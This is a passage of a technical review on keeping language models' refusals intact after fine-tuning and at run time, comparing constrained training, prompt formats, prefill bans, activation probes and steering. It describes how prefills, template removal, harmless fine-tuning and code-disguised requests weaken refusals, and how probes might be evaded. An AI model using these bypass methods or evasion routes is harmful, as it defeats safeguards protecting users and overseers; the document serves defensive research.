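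Strong constraints have to end after the opening of the response. When Qi and colleagues used β = 2 at every position, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%.

### What the warmup contributes

The constrained runs differed from the ordinary ones in another way. They began with a very low learning rate that rose over the first ten steps, a common technique called warmup. The constraint needs this because w is 1 at the start, so a few large steps could break the model's refusals before the constraint has any effect. Qi and colleagues also tested each part separately on Llama 2:

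| Training data | Ordinary | Warmup only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SAMSum summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

They conclude that most of the safety improvement comes from the constraint. That is true for the harmful examples, where warmup alone had no effect. But on the SAMSum data, warmup produced nearly all of the improvement, and the constraint alone produced almost none. Warmup also didn't reduce summary quality, so a developer who trusts the training data should try it first. The constraint makes more sense for a company that lets customers upload data it can't fully check.

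### A retest on newer models

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tested the constrained objective on newer models with a harder data mixture, in which 500 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful, and got much weaker results. On HarmBench requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 78.5% of the time after constrained training, compared with 87.0% after ordinary training. Gemma 2 9B did better, at 42.5% compared with 86.0%. For Qwen 2.5 7B the rate was 80.0% after constrained training, and the constraint also removed the benefit of fine-tuning. Ordinary training raised Qwen's GSM8K accuracy from 56.6% to 81.7%, but constrained training left it at 56.0%.

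Their runs took about 7,500 small steps, while Qi and colleagues' training on harmful examples took at most 50. The constraint reduces the gradient but never sets it to zero, so a long run may still overcome it. The model can also learn harmful content at later tokens with almost no constraint, because β is low there.

They propose constraining particular tokens instead of positions. They pick 50 tokens, such as "cannot" and "but", that the aligned model favours more than its base model does when answering harmful requests, and penalise changes in the relative probabilities of those tokens throughout the reply. With this method, Qwen kept 80.9% accuracy while its HarmBench rate fell to 29.5%, and Llama's rate fell to zero.

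The choice of words may not be the main reason for these results. In a breakdown on a news classification task, restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the HarmBench rate only from 73% to 69%, and weighting them by importance lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing what the model had to match, so that the frozen model made part of its predictions without seeing the user's request. This weakened the influence of harmful requests in the training data. The main comparisons cover only task accuracy and harmful answers, but a method that protects the word "cannot" should also be tested for over-refusal.

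### How much damage harmless data does

Published estimates of how much fine-tuning weakens refusals vary widely. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless instructions, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version that had first received extra safety training, the rate rose from 0% to 85.7%.

These models also lost general ability. The same 100 examples cut Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues describe this loss as mild compared with the loss of safety. But few developers would release a model that had lost 13.6 points on MMLU, so the result is better evidence about careless fine-tuning than about fine-tuning in general.

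LoRA, which uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, did much less harm. After 100 examples, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 2.4% and its MMLU score had barely changed. But after 5,000 examples the harmful rate was 44.8%, so LoRA had mostly delayed the damage. Qwen 2.5 7B reached only 9.1% under the same conditions.

Results from other studies of LoRA differ even with the same model and data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with LoRA substantially lowered its safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) also tested that combination, among others, and found that the model's harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes through the data, then fell back to about its starting level. *Efficiency vs. Alignment*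 (2025) found that methods like LoRA did not consistently raise or lower safety, but that LoRA tended to preserve it better than methods that train an artificial prompt.

Guo and colleagues also provide evidence that harmless fine-tuning hides refusal more than it erases it. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut one damaged model's harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, and another's from 85.7% to 34.9%. In a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, further training on ten safety examples brought the rate to zero. Copying final-layer activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This last result is weaker evidence, because the final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so copying its activations would restore almost any behaviour.

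### Training without the safety prompt

Many operators put a safety prompt in the system message, telling the model to be helpful but avoid harmful content. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend leaving this prompt out of the fine-tuning data and adding it when the model is in use, a method they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". They found that the usual advice, to fine-tune a model in exactly the format used in deployment, including the safety prompt, was bad for safety.

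They compared training and test formats on three models and several tasks. The table shows harmful answers on DirectHarm4, their set of 400 plainly worded harmful requests. ChatDoctor contains medical conversations, and OpenOrca is a general reasoning dataset.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning, safety prompt in use | Never any safety prompt | Safety prompt in training and use | Safety prompt in use only |
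|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 0.0% | 11.0% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenOrca | 0.8% | 36.3% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, ChatDoctor | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.8% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 4.5% | 77.3% | 48.0% | 19.0% |

Adding the prompt only when the model was used was the safest of the three fine-tuned conditions in every row. In the first row, training with the prompt made the model less safe than never using one. Adding the prompt only during use kept most of the gain in task performance. Llama's maths accuracy was 30.0%, compared with 33.5% when the prompt was also in the training data, and GPT-3.5's was 72.4%, compared with 73.1%.

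Stopping training early worked less well than adding the prompt only during use. When training and use had the same format, accuracy and harmful answers generally rose together, so stopping earlier limited harmful answers but also lost some accuracy. When the prompt was added only during use, harmful answers stayed low throughout training.

The GPT-3.5 results came from OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service. Customers of such a service can't use the constrained objective because they can't change the loss function, but they can use this method by leaving a system message out of the training file. There is little more recent evidence from hosted services. Fraser and colleagues ran some tests on GPT-4o mini but warn that the service's lack of transparency makes the results hard to compare with those for open models. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of formats on a current hosted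 model.

### Why a mismatch can help

Fine-tuning a model in one format and using it in another can protect its refusals, even though removing the model's template usually weakens them. This seems to happen because fine-tuning does much of its damage in the format of the training data. The model's safety after fine-tuning then depends on how well it already refused in the format it will be used in, and on how closely that format resembles the fine-tuning format.

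After Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on GSM8K in the plain chat format, it gave harmful answers to 11.0% of requests in that format, 34.1% with the control tokens removed, and 1.1% with the safety prompt added. Both changes make the test format differ from the fine-tuning format, but the model's refusals were already weaker without the control tokens, while they were very strong with the safety prompt, where no fine-tuning had taken place.

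The damage also depends heavily on whether the model is tested in the format used for fine-tuning. When Lyu and colleagues tested models with the safety prompt, the model fine-tuned with that prompt gave harmful answers 18.1% of the time, while models fine-tuned in any of four other formats did so at most 1.1% of the time.

A model fine-tuned on GSM8K with the safety prompt probably learns to ignore the prompt, because every training example pairs it with an answer that has nothing to do with safety. GPT-3.5's results fit this explanation well. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers to 27.3% of requests without the prompt and 0.8% with it. After fine-tuning with the prompt, it gave harmful answers to 27.0% of requests with the prompt, close to its original rate without it.

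*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models unlearn refusals, supports the general idea. It found that a loss of refusals stays mostly local when a fixed surface cue marks the training examples, and spreads to harmful requests when no such cue is available. In two conditions where the original model refused about equally often, the later failure rate on harmful requests was 5% with a fixed cue and 69% without one. Wang, Hu and colleagues ran each condition only once, but the gap is too large to be chance variation. A training template could plausibly act as such a cue.

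However, the damage is only partly tied to format. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the GCG attack succeeded 15% of the time even when the safety prompt was added only after fine-tuning, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. So some of the damage carries over, and the safety prompt hides it on plainly worded requests. The maths skill carries over too, and it isn't clear why a skill should transfer more easily than the damage. Lyu and colleagues say the mechanism is not yet well understood.

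### Where the method fails

Fine-tuning a model with one safety prompt and then using it with another doesn't help much. A model fine-tuned with Llama's standard safety prompt gave harmful answers 6.9% of the time when tested with a different one, called Self-Reminder. The rate was 0.2% for a model fine-tuned without a safety prompt and tested with Self-Reminder.

The method also depends on the model being safe before fine-tuning. Mistral's refusals were already weak, and its rate of 19.0% would be unacceptable in most products. Training Mistral without any control tokens, then using it in the chat format with the safety prompt, lowered the rate to 5.8% but also reduced accuracy by about two points. The same change cut Llama's accuracy from 30.0% to 23.8%, so a larger mismatch between the training and chat formats isn't always worthwhile.

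The most obvious weakness of Lyu and colleagues' method is that somebody has to add the safety prompt, and anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, therefore do the reverse. They use a safety prompt while training a small reasoning model to refuse, then remove it for testing. This makes sense because they are teaching safety and want it to carry over to other formats, whereas Lyu and colleagues are teaching a task and want its side effects confined to the training format. Latif and colleagues report that their training reduced unsafe outputs without the prompt and largely preserved the model's maths ability, but they tested it on only one model.

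Reasoning models raise a further problem for both methods. Their first tokens belong to the reasoning, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* argues that the decision to refuse can come at any point in it, so constraining five opening tokens may protect very little. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained on harmless reasoning became more compliant and could reason themselves into seeing a harmful request as less harmful. It also found that a small amount of safety reasoning data largely fixed this. Latif and colleagues found that switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode, with the same weights, raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points at all four model sizes they tested. A test of Pure Tuning, Safe Testing on a reasoning model would have to judge the reasoning as well as the answer.

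### Decisions in order

1. **Decide whether to fine-tune at all.** GPT-3.5's maths accuracy rose by less than two points after training in the plain format. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the Alpaca instructions, its win rate on a test of instruction-following fell from 82.9% to about 26%. Safety is a poor thing to risk for a gain that small, or for a loss.

2. Establish who will control the prompt. An operator who runs the model behind its own software can train without a safety prompt and add one in use. A developer who releases the weights can't count on that and needs refusals that hold without it.

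3. **Choose gentle training settings.** Warmup is nearly free, and LoRA is a sensible default for small datasets. A lower learning rate helps too, but *DataRx* (2026) found that higher rates gave better task accuracy on most tasks, and that a weakly aligned Mistral model lost safety even at a low one.

4. Add safety examples to the task data, including some that look like the task. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 ordinary harmful requests with refusals to GSM8K. With the safety prompt in both training and use, this cut harmful answers on DirectHarm4 from 15.8% to 2.5%. But the model still failed on 12% of harmful requests written in the style of a maths problem. Without the prompt in training, the figure was 4%. Safety recovery examples are another option, since Llama 2 models that had trained on them before learning the SAMSum task ended at 2.1% instead of 23.4%.

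5. Use a constrained objective if the data may contain harmful examples, and check that the model still learns the task. The Qwen result shows that it may not.

### Checks before and after

A developer needs to run the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning, in the exact format planned for use. Without that baseline, the developer can't tell whether fine-tuning caused a weakness or the weakness was already there, as it was with Mistral.

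Testing the fine-tuned model on one set of harmful requests isn't enough. After training on GSM8K in the plain format, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.3% of AdvBench requests but 11.0% of DirectHarm4 requests. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing this kind of damage, uses several benchmarks for that reason. At least one set should consist of harmful requests in the style of the new task.

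Running the tests with and without the safety prompt shows how much the model's safety depends on that prompt. Testing with a few altered templates and short prefills would show whether fine-tuning has weakened refusals in ways that don't appear in the normal format.

A safety evaluation of a fine-tuned model should also report task accuracy and the quality of the model's ordinary writing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that the automated judge labelled many of these replies unsafe. A developer who looked only at the judge's score would try to repair the model's safety when the problem was that it had stopped writing sentences. The evaluation should test for over-refusal too, especially after the developer adds safety examples.

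Results from a single training run can be misleading. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on the same data with five random seeds, and after four passes its harmfulness score ranged from 73% to 82%. They also found that harmfulness rose or stayed high with more training, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues usually saw it fall again. Developers should test every checkpoint they might release, using more than one seed if possible, and treat differences of a few points as noise.

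## Protecting a model while it is running

An operator can also protect a model without changing its weights, by controlling the text around each message, checking the reply as the model writes it, or changing the model's activations. Because these measures leave out retraining, the operator can use them on a model that someone else trained.

### Controlling the format

The easiest measure is for the server to build the whole template. If customers can send only messages with roles, they can't leave out the assistant header, use another model's markers or add a stray space after the header. The server also has to strip control tokens from messages or turn them into ordinary text, because otherwise text from a user or a web page could close one turn and open another. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't stop imitation markers made of ordinary characters. Edelman and colleagues found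 that these still worked on some models.

That leaves the start of the reply, and some providers no longer let customers write it. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a prefill, while all other models return an error. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* dates the change to Claude 4.6 and lists Claude Mythos Preview among the models that don't accept prefills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* shows that the rule still applied to the latest models. Anthropic is also retiring the models that accept prefills. It has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, and its *Create a Message* gives January 22, 2027 as the end date for Opus 4.5. Of the models listed there, only Haiku 4.5 would then still accept a prefill.

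None of these four documents gives a reason for the change. Security is a plausible motive, but there may also be a practical one, since a prefill switches off thinking on the older models and several of the newer models always think before they answer.

Brůna and colleagues compared what several services allowed at the time of their tests in 2026:

| Service | Continues a customer's partial reply | Lets the customer write the reasoning |
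|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, ignores it | No |
| Gemini 3, main endpoint | No | No |
| Gemini 3, compatibility endpoint | Yes | No separate field |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No separate field |

A provider can easily leave a gap when it removes prefill. Google had removed it from its main Gemini endpoint, but not from the one it offers to software written for OpenAI's interface. Brůna and colleagues used that second endpoint for the prefill tests in the two Gemini rows.

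OpenAI's approach could mislead testers. If a service silently ignores the prefill, a prefill test measures only the ordinary refusal rate, and the model looks robust. An error message is safer because the tester can't miss it.

### What a ban on prefill leaves open

Anthropic's ban on partial-turn prefill doesn't cover full-turn prefill, so customers can still write complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation. Claude 5.1 and later models check whether anything before a block of the model's own reasoning has changed since the model wrote that block. This makes it harder to reuse reasoning in an altered conversation. But a customer can remove the reasoning blocks and send the edited conversation without them, so the check doesn't establish that the earlier messages are genuine.

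The ban has one narrow exception. If a Claude model declines a request partway through its reply, Anthropic can issue a token that lets the customer pass the partial text to another model to continue. The token lasts five minutes. The text has to match what the original model wrote, so customers can't supply their own words.

Brůna and colleagues also note that a model could write the same harmful opening itself if given a system prompt that dictates the form of the answer, a series of examples, or a setting that raises the probability of chosen tokens. Banning prefill removes the most reliable route but not these others. Brůna and colleagues recommend that providers who still accept prefills screen them, and any reasoning the customer supplies, as they would user messages.

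The ban on prefills has drawbacks for ordinary customers. Anthropic used to say that prefilling a few sentences could greatly improve Claude's performance in some cases where it was doing badly. It now recommends structured outputs, which force a reply to follow a given data format, or instructions in the system prompt, which don't guarantee how the reply will start. In one of Anthropic's examples, a prefill that ends just before the letter of a multiple-choice answer lets Opus 4.5 reply with a single token. Opus 5.5 uses 32 tokens for the same question, mostly because it thinks first, and the customer's software has to check that the reply is a single letter.

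Outside evaluators lose more from the prefill ban because they can't measure how the newer Claude models behave at different prefill depths, and Anthropic's published prefill score covers only full turns. Although the ban makes the attack harder to carry out, outsiders also have more difficulty checking whether the underlying model has improved.

None of these controls affects someone who has the weights, because that person runs the server.

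### Making the model reconsider partway through

A server can control the format perfectly and still face prompts that talk the model into starting a harmful answer. Any-Depth Alignment, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, is meant for this case as well as for prefills. It relies on their finding that the assistant header brings out a strong signal of harmfulness even in the middle of a reply. The rethinking version works as follows:

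1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, make a temporary branch of the unfinished reply.
2. Add the assistant header to the branch.
3. Let the model write up to 20 more tokens there.
4. If they contain a refusal phrase, show the user the refusal and stop. Otherwise, discard the branch and continue the original reply.

The probe version skips the extra writing. The model processes the header once, and a probe reads the activations at one header token in a middle layer. If the probe detects harm, the server stops the reply.

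Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with other defences on Gemma 2 9B. The middle column gives the range over four sets of harmful requests. Each request came with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer already written.

| Defence | Refused or blocked at 500 tokens | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model to judge its own reply | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
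| Llama Guard 4 12B | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The probe beat Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, two guard models, which are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. It stayed near 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens on every open model tested. The rethinking version exceeded 95% on most well-aligned models but did much worse on a small DeepSeek model, because it can only bring back refusals that the model has learned to make.

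The false-alarm column mixes two measures. The first two rows count the model's own refusals, while the others seem to count only the added check's alarms. Someone using Gemma with the probe would therefore still get most of the model's original refusals, plus a few more. Results on XSTest also don't always carry over to other material. Llama Guard raised few alarms on XSTest but flagged 13.2% of replies to MMLU's general knowledge questions, while the probe flagged 0.3%.

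### What the checks cost

Because the probe reuses the results the model has already stored for the text so far, each check takes only about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, however long the reply is. Zhang and colleagues report that a guard model of similar size needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a reply of 10,000 tokens. Their comparison assumes that the guard rereads the whole reply at every check. A guard that stored its own results between checks would be faster but would still need the memory.

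The rethinking version takes more compute. Writing 20 extra tokens after every 100 increases the number of tokens generated by up to 20%. In their tests against jailbreak prompts, Zhang and colleagues checked every 25 tokens, which would increase it by up to 80%.

The interval also determines how much harmful text a user can see before a check. With a check every 100 tokens, a user who sees the reply as it is generated could read up to 100 tokens before they are checked, and a short harmful answer could finish before any check. An operator could hold back each stretch of text until it passes and always check the end of the reply, but this would add a short delay.

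Zhang and colleagues also suggest that, in agents, the server could insert the header just before the model acts. This seems promising because a model can refuse in text and still make the harmful tool call, but they haven't tested it.

### A retest on newer models

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) retested both versions of Any-Depth Alignment with prefills written by a Gemma 3 model whose refusals had been removed. With the probe, 500-token prefills led to harmful answers at most 8.9% of the time on any of four models and three benchmarks, compared with 81.8% to 94.0% without a defence. The probe therefore also works on harmful text from a model other than the jailbroken GPT model that wrote its harmful training examples.

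The over-refusal results are less clear. Yang and colleagues scored the same replies with two judges, WildGuard and a DeepSeek model. This table gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that each judge counted as refused, with WildGuard's figure first:

| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% |
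| Qwen3.5 4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% |

By WildGuard's count, the probe makes Gemma 4 refuse most harmless requests, but by the other judge's count it raises the refusal rate by less than four points. Perhaps the probe stopped many replies after they had begun to help, and only WildGuard counted these as refusals. Users would probably find the interrupted replies annoying however they are classified.

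The GSM8K maths results, which don't depend on judging refusals, suggest that the false alarms are real on some models. The probe lowered accuracy from 94% to 86% for Qwen3.5 and from 94% to 85% for Gemma 4, but didn't change it for Llama. Zhang and colleagues had published ready-made probes for Llama and Qwen3 8B, while Yang and colleagues had to train their own for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. An operator who trains a new probe should therefore test it on ordinary tasks rather than assume it will be as precise as the published ones.

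The rethinking version may work better than this table shows, because Yang and colleagues searched for a longer list of refusal phrases when testing harmless requests than when testing harmful ones. A deployed system would have to use one list for both, so it would probably give fewer false alarms or catch more attacks than they reported. The rethinking version left maths accuracy unchanged on all four models.

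### Steering the activations

An operator can change the activations so that the model refuses by itself, instead of stopping the reply. Leong and colleagues wanted the model's safety mechanism to act during the reply as well as in the template region. They used their template-region probes to monitor the reply, and added the harmfulness signal to the activations when a probe detected harmful content. On Gemma 2 9B, this cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 94.3% to 11.9%.

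Deciding when to steer is the hard part. Yang and colleagues tested a method that adds a fixed refusal direction to every request. Llama 3.1 8B then refused about 60% of the harmless XSTest requests, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 84% to 4%. The method also barely lowered the success rate of 500-token prefills on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 90.4% without a defence to 87.5%.

Their own method, J-Anchor, adjusts the steering to each request. As a prefill gets longer, the signals of harmfulness and refusal both weaken, but refusal weakens faster. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal has fallen to its normal level for harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal is still above its normal level for such requests. J-Anchor therefore records both signals at the assistant header, before the prefill can weaken them, and uses them to set how strongly it pushes the model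 back towards refusal.

The method finds its directions with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in the activations at one layer affects the model's final output. Yang and colleagues use the lens to translate lists of words such as "sorry" and "illegal" into directions inside the model. They then measure each signal z in standard deviations from its average on 500 harmless requests. At the header, the method does two things:

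- It switches itself on only if the larger of the main refusal and harmfulness signals, averaged over three layers, is above 0.75.
- It sets a target for each refusal direction i, z*_i = ρ × max(z_i, z_harm), where ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model.

At every token of the prefill, it then changes the activations h to

h + ‖h‖ × Σ σ_i × max(0, z*_i − z_i) × u_i,

where u_i is the refusal direction, z_i is now the current signal and σ_i converts standard deviations back into the scale of the activations. Suppose the refusal signal was 1.5 at the header and the harmfulness signal was 2. With ρ = 3 the target is 6, so if the refusal signal has fallen to 0.5, the method pushes it up by about 5.5 standard deviations. Once the model is writing freely, the method steps in only when a refusal signal falls below its level at the header.

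Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring the refusal signal, but the method also strengthens it, because the target of 6 is well above any value the signal had at the header.

The table compares the defences after 500-token prefills, using the share of StrongREJECT requests that got a harmful answer:

| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
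| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

J-Anchor and the probe are about equally good here, and each is clearly better on one model. Their ranking on over-refusal depends on the judge. J-Anchor refused 5.6% to 16.0% of XSTest requests according to WildGuard, less than the probe on every model, but 5.2% to 15.6% according to the DeepSeek judge, slightly more than the probe on every model. J-Anchor kept maths accuracy within about three points of the original.

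Two control experiments weaken the case for the more elaborate parts of the method. On Gemma 4, pushing the activations in random directions lowered the attack success rate to 0.3%, almost as far as J-Anchor did. Some of the apparent safety on that model may come from replies too damaged to be harmful. Random directions worked much less well on the other models. A simpler refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, also came close to J-Anchor, with attack success rates of 4.5% on Llama and 3.2% on Qwen3.5. This variant had an advantage because Yang and colleagues tuned its settings on the attack benchmarks themselves, but the results suggest that measuring refusal at the header matters more than the Jacobian lens.

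J-Anchor is mainly useful to the fairly narrow group of operators who want to keep offering prefill. A service that refuses prefills already blocks the attack J-Anchor was tested on, and someone who downloads the weights can switch J-Anchor off. The tests used small models and disabled thinking mode on both Qwen models, so they don't show how the method would affect a long chain of reasoning.

### Forcing the first token

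The simplest of these defences changes a single token. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make use of how similar refusals are. In a sample of 50 requests, every refusal from Llama 2 7B Chat began with the token "I".

Their method collects a set of the model's refusals and counts how often each first token occurs. If N refusals have first tokens y_1^(1) … y_1^(N), the probability of starting with token y is

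P(y) = (number of refusals that start with y) / N.

The server draws the first token of every reply from this distribution, and the model writes the rest as usual. For Llama 2, every reply would therefore begin with "I". The model then tends to continue with "cannot" if the request is harmful, but it can still write "I'd be happy to help" if the request is harmless. Gu and colleagues use only one token because longer openings constrain the model too much and make its answers worse. They report that the method greatly reduces harmful output, with almost no delay and little loss of usefulness.

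Forcing the first token is awkward for replies that shouldn't begin with "I", such as computer code or a JSON object. It also can't replace a ban on prefill. None of the eight jailbreaks in their tests was a prefill attack, and a customer who supplies the first words of the reply fills the position where the forced token would go. The two measures would work well together, since a ban on prefill leaves that position free for the server's own token.

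With a reasoning model, an operator would have to choose whether to force a token at the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. This problem doesn't arise with Gu and colleagues' four models, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

### Whether a defence built on the header is fragile

The most effective defences exploit the same dependence on conversation format that makes a model unsafe when someone removes the template or supplies a prefill. Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor both depend on the assistant header, and forcing the first token depends on the opening words.

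A defence that depends on the header is fragile when an outsider controls the header. In a hosted service, the server inserts the header and the attacker can't remove it, so the dependence can work in the operator's favour. The defence is useless against someone running the model locally, but so is a separate guard model.

A more serious worry is that the header signal might vanish as developers change how they train models. Zhang and colleagues think the signal arises because refusal training uses the header repeatedly. If later models learn to refuse in many positions and formats, the signal might weaken, although the defence would also be less necessary for those models. So far the signal has held up fairly well under fine-tuning. On Gemma 2 9B, 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning cut the refusal rate of a model with recovery training from 90% to 10% for prefills 100 tokens deep. The probe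 still caught more than 99% of such prefills after 1,000 steps. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it caught about 90% on Gemma 2 and nearly all on Llama 2.

The probe should also last better than the rethinking version, which needs the model to act on the signal.

J-Anchor can miss a disguised request because it is triggered by the model's activations at the header, before the reply begins, when such a request may look harmless. Chua and colleagues found that hiding a request in code suppressed both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal at that stage. J-Anchor would probably stay off in such a case, however harmful the reply became. The Any-Depth Alignment probe mostly avoids this weakness because it checks again later, when the reply itself provides evidence.

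### An attacker who knows the defence

Most of the evidence comes from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Zhang and colleagues used four established methods in their jailbreak tests, Gu and colleagues used eight, and Yang and colleagues used the same prefills with and without J-Anchor. None of them reports an attack designed to get past the defence. Low attack success rates in these tests show that the defences work against existing attacks, but a determined attacker would look for new ones.

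A proper test of the probe would search for prompts that produce both a harmful answer and a low probe score. Finding them should be harder than finding an ordinary jailbreak, because the answer has to be useful to the attacker without the model internally representing it as harmful. An answer in code or in an unusual language might still satisfy both conditions, and a probe trained only on plain English could miss it. Anyone with a copy of the model and the probe could run such a search automatically, so an operator who uses a public model should train a separate probe and keep it private.

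The other defences need different tests. For the rethinking version, testers should look for replies after which the model either declines without using a listed refusal phrase or doesn't decline at all. For J-Anchor, they should try a prefill after a disguised request that keeps the signal at the header below the threshold. For the forced token, they should try requests whose helpful answer would naturally begin with that token. Testers should know exactly how each defence works and have as many attempts as a real attacker would.
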